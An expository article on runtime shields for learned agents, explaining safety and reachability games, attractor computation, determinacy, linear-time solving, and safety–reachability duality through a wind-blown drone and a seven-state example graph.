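# Safety games and reachability games for runtime shields around learned agents

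## What does a shield do, and what does it have to guarantee?

A runtime shield monitors a learned agent while it works and stops any action that could lead to a forbidden situation. The agent is often a neural network that nobody can check line by line. The shield is far simpler, and engineers compute it beforehand from a model of the agent's surroundings and an exact statement of what must never happen. Researchers first proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that respond to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Whether a shield exists for a given task is a question about a game on a graph between two players, the agent and its surroundings.

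*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone carrying a package across a grid of cells, some of which hold buildings. The drone must never hit a building, but wind can push it off course.

### Why training by reward gives no guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state at each step, picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Everything outside the agent that influences the next state (the wind, other aircraft) is the environment. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that taking any action *a* in any state *s* leads to state *s*′. On the drone's grid, the states are cells and the actions are the four compass directions. A drone that heads north from cell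 4A arrives in 4B with probability *p*, but with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it into 5B, which is a building.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^*t* *r*_*t*], where *r*_*t* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

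This quantity is an average, so a policy that sometimes crashes can score higher than one that never does. In a small Pac-Man game, *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses rewards of +100 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step. With those rewards, an added penalty of 100 for hitting a building, and no discounting, a safe route of 20 steps earns the drone 81. A route of 10 steps between the buildings earns 91 if it succeeds, and its expected reward is still about 83 if it ends in a crash 4% of the time. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the ranking, but the shorter route would rank higher again if its crash risk were small enough. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result from an experiment in which the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. The unshielded agent settled on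 the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of collision.

The agent also has to explore to learn about penalties, so it may well try a harmful action before learning that it is harmful. A popular alternative adds a second number, a cost, and looks for the best policy whose expected total cost stays under a limit. That limit again applies to an average, and Goodall and colleagues note that one common family of methods for this problem often violates the limit heavily during training.

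### Before the agent or after it

A shield intervenes in the loop between agent and environment and leaves the reward unchanged. A pre-shield, placed before the agent, reads the state and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, placed after the agent, reads the state and the agent's chosen action, passes the action on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. For the drone next to a building, the pre-shield would leave "north" off the list, while the post-shield would let the agent choose north and then replace it with west.

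In theory, pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows how to convert between them: the actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged are the ones that the matching pre-shield allows, and specifying a replacement for every other action turns a pre-shield into a post-shield. In practice, they differ in how they affect learning. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several standard algorithms, but not all, have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any learning algorithm, but it can confuse the learner. If the agent chooses north and the shield substitutes west, the agent may credit north with the reward for going west. Crediting the reward to the executed action fixes this. A post-shield also needs a way to choose the replacement, and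 Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list some options: a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, the action with the least risk, or the safe action that the agent itself rates highest.

Wherever it is placed, a shield must guarantee safety both during and after training, and it must interfere as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues make the second requirement precise by letting the shield forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety. Without this requirement, the problem would often be trivial. For example, a shield could prevent a drone from hitting anything by never letting it take off.

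An action is safe only if the next cell is free of buildings and the drone can continue safely from there, whatever the wind does. The same must hold at each later cell. This can be modeled as a game in which the drone must always have some action that keeps it safe against every possible response by the wind.

### The game graph

*Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A game graph is a directed graph in which every state belongs to one of two players, here the agent and the environment. A token starts on some state. The player who owns that state chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it, then the owner of the new state does the same. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck, and its infinite path is called a play. Both players see the whole graph and every move.

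The drone's MDP becomes such a game if we remove the probabilities and let the environment choose the outcome. Suppose the drone is in cell 3A and the agent picks north. The token moves to an intermediate state, "3A, heading north", which belongs to the environment. Two edges leave this state, one to 3B, where the drone was heading, and one to 4B, where a gust would take it. The order of moves matters because the agent commits to an action before it knows whether there will be a gust. In the games of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first and the system responds. That order suits a controller that can read its inputs before acting, and it can only make the agent's task easier.

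A strategy is a function that gives a player's next move after every finite play. It is positional if that move depends only on the current state. An objective for the agent is a set of plays that count as wins. The agent's strategy is winning from a state *v* if every play that starts in *v* and follows the strategy belongs to the objective, no matter how the environment moves. The agent's winning region is the set of states from which it has a winning strategy.

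Two objectives matter most for shields. Write a play as *v*₀, *v*₁, *v*₂, and so on.

- **Safety:** for a set *F* of safe states, the agent wins if *v*_*i* is in *F* for every *i*.
- **Reachability:** for a set *T* of target states, the agent wins if *v*_*i* is in *T* for at least one *i*.

For the drone, *F* contains every cell without a building, and *T* might contain only the delivery address. A drone that never leaves its landing pad wins the safety game but loses the reachability game.

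The player in a safety game tries to stay in *F*, whereas the learned agent is a neural network trained to collect reward. A shield restricts the network to moves that the safety player could make without losing.

### Invariants, safety properties and liveness properties

The safety objective above constrains each state separately. The RWTH Aachen lecture notes *Safety and Liveness Properties* call such a requirement an invariant, meaning a condition on single states that must hold at every position of the sequence. For example, "the drone is not in a building" is an invariant.

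Many sensible safety requirements are not invariants. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example that a drone must reach its target within 30 minutes. No single position of the drone breaks this rule, but once the drone has flown for 30 minutes without arriving, it has broken the rule permanently. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property as any set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a sequence in the set. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, says that one can point to the place where a safety property is violated. Every invariant is a safety property, because no continuation can undo the first bad state.

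Without the deadline, the drone only has to reach its target eventually. This is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. The definition covers all sequences of states, including physically impossible ones. "Eventually arrives" is therefore still a liveness property when the drone's battery can go flat, even though the game graph has no path from a flat battery to the target. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the target, and touch no building before then" combines the safety property of touching no building before reaching the target with the liveness property of eventually reaching it.

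Shields mostly enforce safety properties, because a violation happens at a definite moment and the shield can act before it. But in a safety game, each state is safe or unsafe on its own, and the 30-minute rule depends on the past. The solution is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If one step takes a minute, a small automaton (a machine with finitely many states) can track the flight. It has 30 counting states, for 0 to 29 minutes without arrival, plus an "arrived" state and a "late" state. The count goes up by one each minute. The automaton moves to "arrived" if the drone reaches the target, or to "late" if the thirtieth minute passes without arrival, and then stays there.

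The next step is to form the product, whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. The rule becomes the invariant that a pair's automaton state is never "late". A grid of 100 cells gives at most 3,200 pairs, and any method for ordinary safety games applies to them. Alshiekh and colleagues do the same with the rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Their automaton has to track how long the valve has been open. They also note that a known procedure builds the automaton from a safety rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next".

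The extra memory can grow quickly. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study limits on speed, acceleration and further derivatives of position. Position alone is not enough to judge safety, since a car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but dangerous at high speed. A limit on the *k*-th derivative is a condition on *k* + 1 consecutive states, so a speed limit compares two positions and an acceleration limit compares three. Storing all *k* + 1 states turns the limit into an invariant, but for an acceleration limit over 100 positions, this gives a million triples. Their improved method stores only the last *k* states, because the candidate next state supplies the missing one, which reduces the million triples to 10,000 pairs. They prove that *k* is the smallest number of stored states that works in general.

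So a method for solving games with a plain set of safe states also works for any safety property that a finite automaton can track, though the game graph is larger.

### Why the wind counts as an adversary

Modeling the wind as a player who wants the drone to crash accounts for every possible sequence of gusts. A strategy that keeps the drone safe against an opponent who always picks the worst gust also keeps it safe under every other sequence. This approach needs no probabilities, which is useful when there are too few measurements to estimate them, and its guarantee is absolute.

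"Every possible" means every gust in the graph. If the model lets the wind move the drone by one cell but a storm moves it by two, the proof doesn't cover the storm. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the model to be conservative, which means it may leave out detail but must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the model marks a dangerous cell as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it.

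A shield that guards against the worst case has to be cautious. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers two moves from cell 4A, north and east. East leads into a building whatever the wind does, and north leads into one if the wind is bad. The game therefore treats 4A as lost, however unlikely the bad gust is. The shield has to keep the drone out of 4A and out of any cell from which the wind could force it there, which can rule out much of the airspace near buildings. In the article's wind experiment, a shield that tolerated no risk over 20 steps (and so forbade the same moves as a 20-step game would) sent the drone all the way around a building. The drone ended with a lower reward than it did under shields that tolerated a risk of 3% or 5%.

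If another aircraft may behave in any way, there may be no strategy that rules out a collision, and then no shield can give an absolute guarantee. A shield can instead give a probabilistic guarantee by allowing an action if the risk after it stays below some threshold. This offers less protection over long periods. If the risk of an accident is one in a thousand at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of an accident is about 63% over a thousand steps, and an accident is practically certain over an unlimited run. The adversarial reading is therefore less extreme than it first looks for an agent that has to operate indefinitely.

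On either reading, the shield has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, while nothing has gone wrong yet. One step from the edge, every available action may be bad, and then a shield that can only choose among actions cannot prevent the failure. A shield with an absolute guarantee therefore exists for exactly those starting states from which the agent can keep the play safe forever, whatever the environment does.

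## When can an agent stay in a safe set whatever the environment does?

The agent can stay in the safe set from a given state exactly when the environment cannot force it out. Although the agent must stay safe forever, any failure happens after a finite number of moves, so one can work backwards from the unsafe states and collect every state from which the environment can force the agent into one. The remaining states are the agent's winning region.

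Let *V* be the set of all states, *F* the set of safe states and *U* the set of unsafe ones. The environment's attractor to *U* is the set of states from which the environment can force a visit to *U*. The agent can enforce the invariant *F* from a state *v* if and only if *v* lies outside this attractor. The agent clearly cannot stay safe from a state inside the attractor. The converse needs a proof, which has to rule out states from which the environment cannot force a visit to *U* but the agent cannot guarantee avoiding one either.

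### Forcing the next state

The construction begins with a single move. For any set *X* of states, let Pre_env(*X*) be the set of states from which the environment can make sure that the next state is in *X*. It contains:

- every environment state with at least one move into *X*;
- every agent state whose moves all lead into *X*.

The environment needs "at least one" move into *X* from its own states, because it chooses the move there, but it needs "all" moves from the agent's states to lead into *X*, because the agent could choose any of them. Swapping the two players gives Pre_ag(*X*), the states from which the agent can force the next state to be in *X*. Svozil (2021), in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms*, calls this one-step forcing operator the controllable predecessor.

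If a state is not in Pre_env(*X*), the agent can keep the next state outside *X*. When the agent owns the state, at least one of its moves leads outside *X*, and when the environment owns it, no move leads into *X*. So from any state, either the environment can force the next state into *X* or the agent can keep it outside. The proof below extends this to infinitely many moves.

Every state must have at least one move because an agent state without any would satisfy "all moves lead into *X*" for every *X*. The construction would then wrongly count a drone that has landed and switched off as having lost. Giving such a state a move back to itself prevents this.

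### Building the attractor round by round

Let *A*₀ = *U*, and for each *k* let *A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ ∪ Pre_env(*A*ₖ). Then *A*ₖ is the set of states from which the environment can force a visit to *U* within *k* moves. The sets never shrink, and once a round adds nothing, no later round will. If there are *n* states and at least one is unsafe, at most *n* − 1 rounds can add anything. The final set *A* is the attractor.

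Bertrand and colleagues define the rank of a state as the smallest *k* for which the state is in *A*ₖ. Unsafe states have rank 0, and states outside the attractor have no rank.

The following graph has seven states, and only state 6 is unsafe.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | 2, 3, 7 | none |
| 2 | agent | 1, 4 | none |
| 3 | environment | 1, 6 | 1 |
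| 4 | environment | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | agent | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | either (unsafe) | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | environment | 1, 2 | none |

The construction starts from *A*₀ = {6}. In the first round, state 3 joins because the environment can move from there to 6. State 5 joins because the agent's only move from there is to 6. State 4 does not join yet, since neither 2 nor 5 is in *A*₀. This gives *A*₁ = {3, 5, 6}.

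In the second round, the environment can move from 4 to 5, so state 4 joins the set and *A*₂ = {3, 4, 5, 6}. The third round adds nothing, because from 1 the agent can still go to 2 or 7, from 2 it can go to 1, and from 7 the environment can only go to 1 or 2. The attractor is therefore {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the agent can stay safe if play starts in state 1, 2 or 7.

To keep the agent in these three states, a shield must block the moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. In state 1 the agent can still move to 2 or 7, but in state 2 it has to return to 1. Neither blocked move leads directly to the unsafe state, so a filter that looked only one move ahead would allow both. The only agent move it would forbid is the one from 5 to 6, where the agent has no other move.

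The result depends on who owns each state. Every state in this graph has a path to 6, so an ordinary path search would mark all seven as losing. If the agent made all the moves, it would lose only from 5 and 6, because it could always move from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2.

The drone's game works the same way, except that each time step has two moves, one by the drone and one by the wind. The intermediate states for heading north and heading east from cell 4A join the lost states in the first round, and 4A joins them in the second. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts in time steps, so each of its steps covers two of these rounds. It marks the cells from which the wind can force a collision in one, two and three steps, and calls them dangerous to distinguish them from the buildings. For example, if 4B is lost, so is 3A, because a gust can carry the drone from 3A into 4B whether it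 heads north or east. This is true even though 4A lies between 3A and the building at 5A.

### Why the criterion is exact

Let *W* be the set of states outside the attractor *A*. The proof has to show that the agent can stay safe if play starts anywhere in *W*, and that the environment can force a visit to *U* if play starts anywhere in *A*.

**The agent can stay in *W* forever if the play starts there.** Every agent state in *W* has at least one move that stays in *W*. If all its moves led into the attractor *A*, the state would have joined *A* one round after the last of its successors. Every move from an environment state in *W* also stays in *W*, because a single move into *A* would have been enough for that state to join *A*. The agent therefore picks any move that stays in *W* on each of its turns, and by induction the play never leaves *W*. The play is safe because all unsafe states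 were in *A* from the beginning.

**From *A*, the environment can force the play into *U*.** Take a state of rank *k*, where *k* is at least 1. It joined in round *k*, so it is in Pre_env(*A*ₖ₋₁). If it belongs to the environment, at least one move leads to a state of rank *k* − 1 or less, and the environment's strategy is to take such a move. If it belongs to the agent, every move leads to a state of rank *k* − 1 or less. The rank therefore falls by at least 1 with every move, so the play reaches rank 0, and hence an unsafe state, after at most *k* moves.

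In the example, state 4 has rank 2. From there, the environment moves to state 5, which has rank 1, and the agent then has to move to state 6. If the environment had moved from state 4 to state 2 instead, the agent could have stayed safe forever.

The rank is also the exact number of moves it takes to reach a crash if both players play optimally. An environment state's rank is one more than the lowest rank among its next states, because the environment tries to cause the crash as soon as possible. An agent state's rank is one more than the highest, because the agent tries to delay the crash. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) groups the states by rank into shells and uses the shell sizes to compare designs of computer networks. A network whose lost states mostly have high ranks gives its defender more time between the fatal mistake and the damage.

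The proof uses the finiteness of the graph to guarantee that there is a "last" successor to join. Suppose instead that an agent state has infinitely many moves, and that the *n*-th one leads into a corridor that ends in a crash after exactly *n* steps. Every corridor has a finite rank, but the ranks have no maximum, so the agent state does not join in any finite round. The state is still losing, because the agent can delay the crash for as many steps as it likes but cannot avoid it. Bertrand and colleagues handle such graphs by continuing the rounds beyond all the finite ones, and the result still holds. If each state has only finitely many moves, the finite rounds are enough even on an infinite graph.

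### One of the players always wins

Every state is either in *A*, from which the environment has a winning strategy, or in *W*, from which the agent has one, so safety games are determined.

This rules out the intermediate case raised at the start of the section. If the agent has no strategy that keeps it in the safe set against every behaviour of the environment, then the environment has a single strategy that forces the agent out of the set whatever the agent does, even if the agent is given that strategy in advance.

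Determinacy can fail when the players can't see each other's moves. Suppose the agent and the environment each secretly pick left or right, and a crash follows if the picks differ. Each player could win if it knew the other's pick, but neither has a strategy that wins against both picks. In the games used here, the players take turns and see every move, so one of them always has a winning strategy.

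Hsain and Almuhammadi use determinacy to certify networks. In their game, the agent defends a network segment against an intruder, and the state records whether each computer is clean, compromised, detected, isolated or destroyed. If the initial state is in the defender's winning region, the defender has a strategy that works against every attack the model allows. If it is not, they have proved that no such strategy exists. Training a defender by trial and error cannot prove this, because a better search might succeed where the training failed.

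A positive certificate does not show how well the system runs while it stays safe. Hsain and Almuhammadi certified a reference network and four variants as defensible, then had a learning attacker play against a learning defender with the shield active. On average, 22.7% of the hosts stayed clean in one variant and 80.7% in another, although the two games had nearly identical winning regions and shells.

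The strategies in the proof are also positional, meaning that each player's move depends only on the current state. The agent picks a move that stays in *W*, and the environment picks a move that lowers the rank. So if the agent can win from a state at all, it can win without memory, and the same positional strategy works from every state in the winning region. For the seven-state graph, "from 1 go to 2, from 2 go to 1" is a complete winning strategy for the agent.

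This result allows a shield to be a simple table with one row per state. It also covers rules that depend on the past, such as the drone's 30-minute limit, because the state includes the minutes flown.

### Each move needs checking only once

The obvious way to compute the attractor is to scan the whole graph in every round for states that now qualify. This can waste a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 agent states form a chain in which each state's only move leads to the next, and the last leads to an unsafe state. Every round adds just one state, so the method makes 1,000 passes over about 1,000 moves, or about a million checks. *Featured Games* (2020) gives a quadratic bound for this method.

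A better algorithm checks only the moves that lead into newly lost states. For each state, it needs a list of the moves that end there. For each agent state, it also keeps a counter, initially 0, of the moves already known to lead to lost states. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Mark all unsafe states as lost and put them in a queue.
2. Take the first state *t* out of the queue and go through all the moves that end in *t*. Skip any move whose starting state *s* already has a mark.
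3. If *s* belongs to the environment, mark it as lost and put it in the queue. If *s* belongs to the agent, add 1 to its counter, and if the counter now equals the total number of moves from *s*, mark *s* as lost and put it in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The states without a mark form the agent's winning region.

On the seven-state graph, the queue starts with state 6. The moves into state 6 come from states 3, 5 and 6. State 3 belongs to the environment, so it is lost at once. State 5 belongs to the agent and has only one move, so it is lost when its counter goes from 0 to 1. The algorithm skips state 6 because it is already marked.

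State 3 is next in the queue. The only move into it is from state 1, whose counter rises to 1 out of 3. State 5 follows, and the environment can move there from state 4, so state 4 is lost. State 4 is last, and the only move into it is from state 2, whose counter rises to 1 out of 2. The queue is now empty. States 1, 2 and 7 are unmarked, which agrees with the result of the rounds.

The counters that never filled up show how many moves a shield has to block in each agent state of the winning region. Here, it has to block one move in state 1 and one in state 2.

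Each state enters the queue at most once, and the algorithm looks at a move only when it takes the move's end state out of the queue. It therefore looks at each move at most once and runs in O(*m*) time, where *m* is the number of moves. Some authors write O(*n* + *m*) for *n* states, which is the same bound because every state has at least one move. Bertrand and colleagues give a version that processes the states round by round, so it also computes all the ranks in linear time. They assume that adding 1 to a counter takes constant time, which is realistic for graphs that fit in a computer's memory. In the stricter Turing machine model, the time grows by a factor of log *n*.

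*Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2008) shows that the algorithm often does even less work. It looks only at moves that end in the attractor (6 of the 13 in the example), and it can create a state's counter when it first needs one. If only a small part of a large graph is lost, the algorithm never visits most of the rest.

The algorithm needs the lists of incoming moves. Giannetti (2024), in *A Time-Efficient Algorithm for Solving Finite Reachability and Safety Games*, gets them by storing a second copy of the graph with all the moves reversed, which takes one pass over the original to create. He notes that the reversed graph helps most in the early rounds, when the set of lost states is small, and on sparse graphs, where each state has few neighbours.

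Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the published edition of *Games on Graphs*, calls the linear-time solution of reachability games the most fundamental result in the book. The result also covers safety games, because the environment in a safety game is trying to reach *U*. The drone with a 30-minute limit had at most 3,200 pairs of a cell and an automaton state. With four headings per pair and two possible winds per heading, there are at most 12,800 moves by the drone and 25,600 by the wind. An ordinary computer can go through these 38,400 moves in a fraction of a second. But the graph can be exponentially larger than the description from which an engineer generates it, so a running time linear in the size of the graph can be exponential in the size of the description.

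### Why a smaller set can be easier to defend

In the seven-state graph, the currently safe states are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. From some of these states, the agent cannot keep the play in the set, but it can keep the play in the smaller set {1, 2, 7} from every state in that set. A smaller set can be easier to stay in because, although the agent has fewer states to move to, there are also fewer states from which it must be able to stay in the set.

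A set is enforceable if the agent can keep the play inside it from every state in it. This holds exactly when each agent state in the set has at least one move that stays in the set, and no environment state in the set has a move that leaves it. Chatterjee calls such a set closed for the environment, or a trap for the environment. The four sets below show how a set can gain or lose enforceability as it shrinks.

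| Set | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7} | no | the environment can move from 3 to 6, and the agent must move from 5 to 6 |
| {1, 2, 7} | yes | the agent has moves that stay inside, and the environment can only go from 7 to 1 or 2 |
| {1, 7} | no | the environment can move from 7 to 2 |
| {1, 2} | yes | the agent can go back and forth between 1 and 2 |

Removing states 3, 4 and 5 eliminates the states where the environment could cause a safety violation or the agent had no safe move. State 2 must remain because the agent needs it to stay safe.

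So a list of forbidden situations is only the starting point for a shield. An engineer can usually write down *F* by checking each state separately, for example for a building in that cell. Whether a set is enforceable depends on the moves between its states, and finding out requires solving the game.

*F* always has a largest enforceable subset, because any union of enforceable sets is enforceable. From an agent state in the union, the agent can choose the move that keeps it inside whichever set the state came from, and from an environment state, every move stays inside that set. The union of all enforceable subsets of *F* is therefore enforceable and contains each of them. This largest subset is the winning region *W*. *W* is enforceable by the proof above, and every enforceable subset of *F* lies inside *W* because the agent can stay safe from every state in such a subset. When *W* is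 empty, no state allows an absolute guarantee of safety.

One can also find *W* by starting with *F* and removing states, a method Giannetti describes as proceeding forward. Each round keeps only the states from which the agent can ensure that the next state is in the current set. In the example, the first round removes 3 and 5, which leaves {1, 2, 4, 7}. State 4 survives this round because both of its successors, 2 and 5, are still in the set. The second round removes 4 because 5 is gone, and the third round changes nothing. The states leave in the same order in which they joined the attractor, which reflects a general duality between staying in a set and reaching one.

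### Changing the moves changes the winning region

If the starting state is lost, a designer can try to change the system or reconsider the assumptions about the environment. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that taking moves away from the environment never shrinks the agent's winning region. If the environment can no longer move from 3 to 6, for example, it has to move from 3 to 1, so state 3 becomes safe to enter. The winning region grows to {1, 2, 3, 7}, and the shield has to block only the move from 2 to 4.

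Such a restriction on the environment must remove the forbidden moves from the game. Marking the states that follow those moves as unsafe has the opposite effect, because it lets the environment win by making a forbidden move. For example, if the wind can gust at most three times during a flight, but the model marks every state after a fourth gust as unsafe, the wind can win by gusting four times. Hsain and Almuhammadi show that this mistake can make the attractor cover the whole game. They therefore use the safety requirement to decide where the attractor starts, and the assumptions about the environment to decide which moves it can make.

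Removing moves from the agent never enlarges its winning region, and removing a single move can empty it. Suppose we remove the agent's move from state 2 to state 1 in the original graph. Its only remaining move from state 2 leads to state 4, so state 2 joins the attractor in the third round. State 7 joins in the fourth, because the environment can move from it to state 2. By the fifth round, all three moves from state 1 lead to lost states, and the agent has no safe starting state.

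## Is maintaining a property the dual of reaching one?

The attractor answers a question about staying in a set by way of a question about reaching one. Papers on games therefore often call safety and reachability dual, but the word covers three different claims:

- The agent can always stay in *P* exactly when the environment cannot reach a state outside *P*. This is true.
- The agent's ability to stay in *P* mirrors the same agent's ability to reach *P*. This is false.
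- An algorithm that finds where the agent can reach a set can also find where the agent can stay in one. This holds for some classes of games and fails for others.

### Negation changes the player

A play either stays in the safe set *F* forever or visits the unsafe set *U*. The agent therefore loses a play of the safety game exactly when the environment wins that play in the reachability game with target *U*. In *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) express this by equating Reach(*T*) with the set of plays that are not in Safe(*V* ∖ *T*), where *V* is the set of all states.

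That equation carries over to strategies only because turn-based games with full information are determined. Svozil states that outside either player's attractor to a set, the other player can keep the play away from that set forever.

The same argument applies to a single move and gives *V* ∖ Pre_env(*X*) = Pre_ag(*V* ∖ *X*), where Pre_env and Pre_ag are the one-step forcing operators for the environment and the agent.

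The environment's attractor *A* to *U* satisfies *A* = *U* ∪ Pre_env(*A*), because another round would add nothing to it. A solution of such an equation is called a fixed point, and *A* is the smallest one. Taking the complement of both sides gives *W* = *F* ∩ Pre_ag(*W*), where *W* is the agent's winning region. *W* is the largest solution of this equation, because taking complements reverses inclusion.

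So negation replaces the unsafe set with the safe set, "or" with "and", and the smallest solution with the largest. It also replaces the environment with the agent, which is easy to overlook.

| Problem | Equation | Solution needed |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reaches *U* | *X* = *U* ∪ Pre_env(*X*) | smallest |
| The agent stays in *F* = *V* ∖ *U* | *X* = *F* ∩ Pre_ag(*X*) | largest |
| The agent reaches *T* | *X* = *T* ∪ Pre_ag(*X*) | smallest |
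| The environment keeps the play out of *T* | *X* = (*V* ∖ *T*) ∩ Pre_env(*X*) | largest |

The answers in the top two rows are complements of each other, as are those in the bottom two. No such rule links the agent's two problems, which both use Pre_ag.

### The agent's two problems

On the seven-state graph, let *P* contain only state 7. The computation of where the agent can reach *P* starts with {7}. It adds state 1, because the agent can move from there to 7, and then state 2, because the agent can move from there to 1. No other state qualifies, so the agent can reach *P* from 1, 2 and 7. The computation of where the agent can stay in *P* also starts with {7}, but it removes states from which the agent cannot keep the play inside *P*. State 7 belongs to the environment, which has to move to 1 or 2, so state 7 is removed and the agent cannot stay in *P* from any state.

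Maintaining a property is never easier than reaching it, because a play that stays in *P* has already visited *P* in its first state. But an agent that can avoid one state can't necessarily reach another. From states 1, 2 and 7, the agent can avoid state 6 forever, but it can't force a visit to state 5, because the only way there is through state 4, where the environment can always go back to state 2.

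Confusing the two players can make a shield unsafe. Suppose an engineer computes the states from which the agent can force a visit to state 6, and treats all the others as safe. The agent can force a visit only from 5 and 6, so the engineer would treat {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} as safe. A shield based on this set would let the agent move from 1 to 3, and the environment could then move to 6. In states 3 and 4, the agent can neither force a visit to 6 nor prevent one. The engineer should have computed the states from which the environment can force a visit to 6, and treated the others as safe.

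The choice between the smallest and the largest solution matters just as much. With *F* = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, the equation *X* = *F* ∩ Pre_ag(*X*) has two solutions, the empty set and {1, 2, 7}. State 1 is safe because the agent can go to 2, and state 2 is safe because it can go back to 1. Each state's safety depends on the other's, but a play that alternates between them forever stays in *F*, so the larger solution is correct.

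For reachability, circular reasoning gives wrong answers. The set of all seven states solves *X* = {7} ∪ Pre_ag(*X*), because every state has a move that stays in the set. Under this solution, 6 would count as a state from which the agent can reach 7, just because 6 leads to itself. The smallest solution, {1, 2, 7}, contains only states from which a finite chain of forced moves leads to the target.

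### A deadline can turn reaching into staying

The difference comes from infinite plays. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) considers games that can end in terminal positions, some of which are winning for a player. If every play ends, the player reaches a winning position exactly when she avoids all the other terminal positions, so reaching and avoiding are the same objective for her. If a play goes on forever without reaching any terminal position, she loses if her objective is to reach a winning position, but wins if it is to avoid the other terminal positions.

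The drone with a 30-minute limit is an example of the first case. After 30 minutes, the drone either has arrived or is late, so it reaches the address in time exactly when it is never late.

Any reachability game on a finite graph can be turned into a safety game for the same agent by adding a deadline. If the agent can force a visit to the target in a graph with *n* states, it can do so within *n* − 1 moves, by the same ranks that measure the environment's progress towards a crash, so a deadline of *n* − 1 moves does not change who wins. The safety game pairs each state with a count of the moves made so far, and requires that the count never passes *n* − 1 before the play has visited the target. This game has about *n*² states, or about a trillion for a graph with a million states, whereas the attractor method would solve the original game directly.

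### When one algorithm can solve both problems

Suppose a program takes any game from some class and a target, and returns the states from which the agent can reach the target. One can use it to find the states of a game *G* from which the agent can stay in *F*, as follows.

1. Exchange the players' moves. In the new game *G*\*, the agent can do whatever the environment could do in *G*, and the environment can do whatever the agent could do.
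2. Run the program on *G*\* with the target *V* ∖ *F*.
3. Take all the states that the program did not return.

The program returns the states from which the agent can leave *F* in *G*\*, and these are the states from which the environment can force the play out of *F* in *G*. The method is therefore correct for a class of games if every game in the class is determined, the program accepts *V* ∖ *F* as a target, and *G*\* is in the class whenever *G* is.

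In the seven-state graph, the environment owns states 1, 2 and 5 after the exchange, and the agent owns states 3, 4 and 7. With the target {6}, the program returns {3, 4, 5, 6}. The remaining states, {1, 2, 7}, are the correct answer. The exchange works for every finite game graph because the definition lets either player own any state.

Exchanging the players can fail if they have different kinds of moves. The drone chooses headings and the wind chooses gusts, so a program that only handles agents with four headings might reject the exchanged game, in which the agent chooses gusts. A program for all finite game graphs avoids this problem because it accepts both games. In general, this solution requires a larger class of games that allows the exchange and that an algorithm can still solve.

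Maintaining a property may not be the dual of reaching it. In *Connectivity Games over Dynamic Networks*, Grüner, Radmacher and Thomas (2011) study games in which one player deletes nodes of a network and the other repairs or extends it. They find "no direct duality" between keeping the network connected and connecting a disconnected one. Under some sets of rules, an algorithm can decide whether the repairing player can do the first, but no algorithm can decide whether that player can do the second. The complement rule still holds because these games are determined, but the players cannot exchange roles, since one can only delete nodes and the other can only repair or extend the network.

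### When both players move at once

In the drone's game, the drone commits to a heading and the wind then responds, but real wind can change while the drone is still choosing. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, note that conditions can become difficult while a drone is landing, and that robots sharing a space move at the same time. In a concurrent game, both players choose an action in every state without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together determine the next state.

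The complement argument relied on only one player moving at a time, so it no longer applies when both players choose simultaneously. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Concurrent Reachability Games* describes a game called Left-or-Right, in which one player throws a snowball at the left or the right window while the other stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play another round. Because both choices are secret, the thrower can't force a hit and the other player can't force a miss, whereas in a turn-based game one of them always could.

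Random choices restore much of the duality. A thrower who chooses by tossing a fair coin in every round misses *k* times in a row with probability at most 1/2^*k*, so the thrower eventually hits with probability 1. If there is only one round, the best either player can guarantee is winning with probability 1/2.

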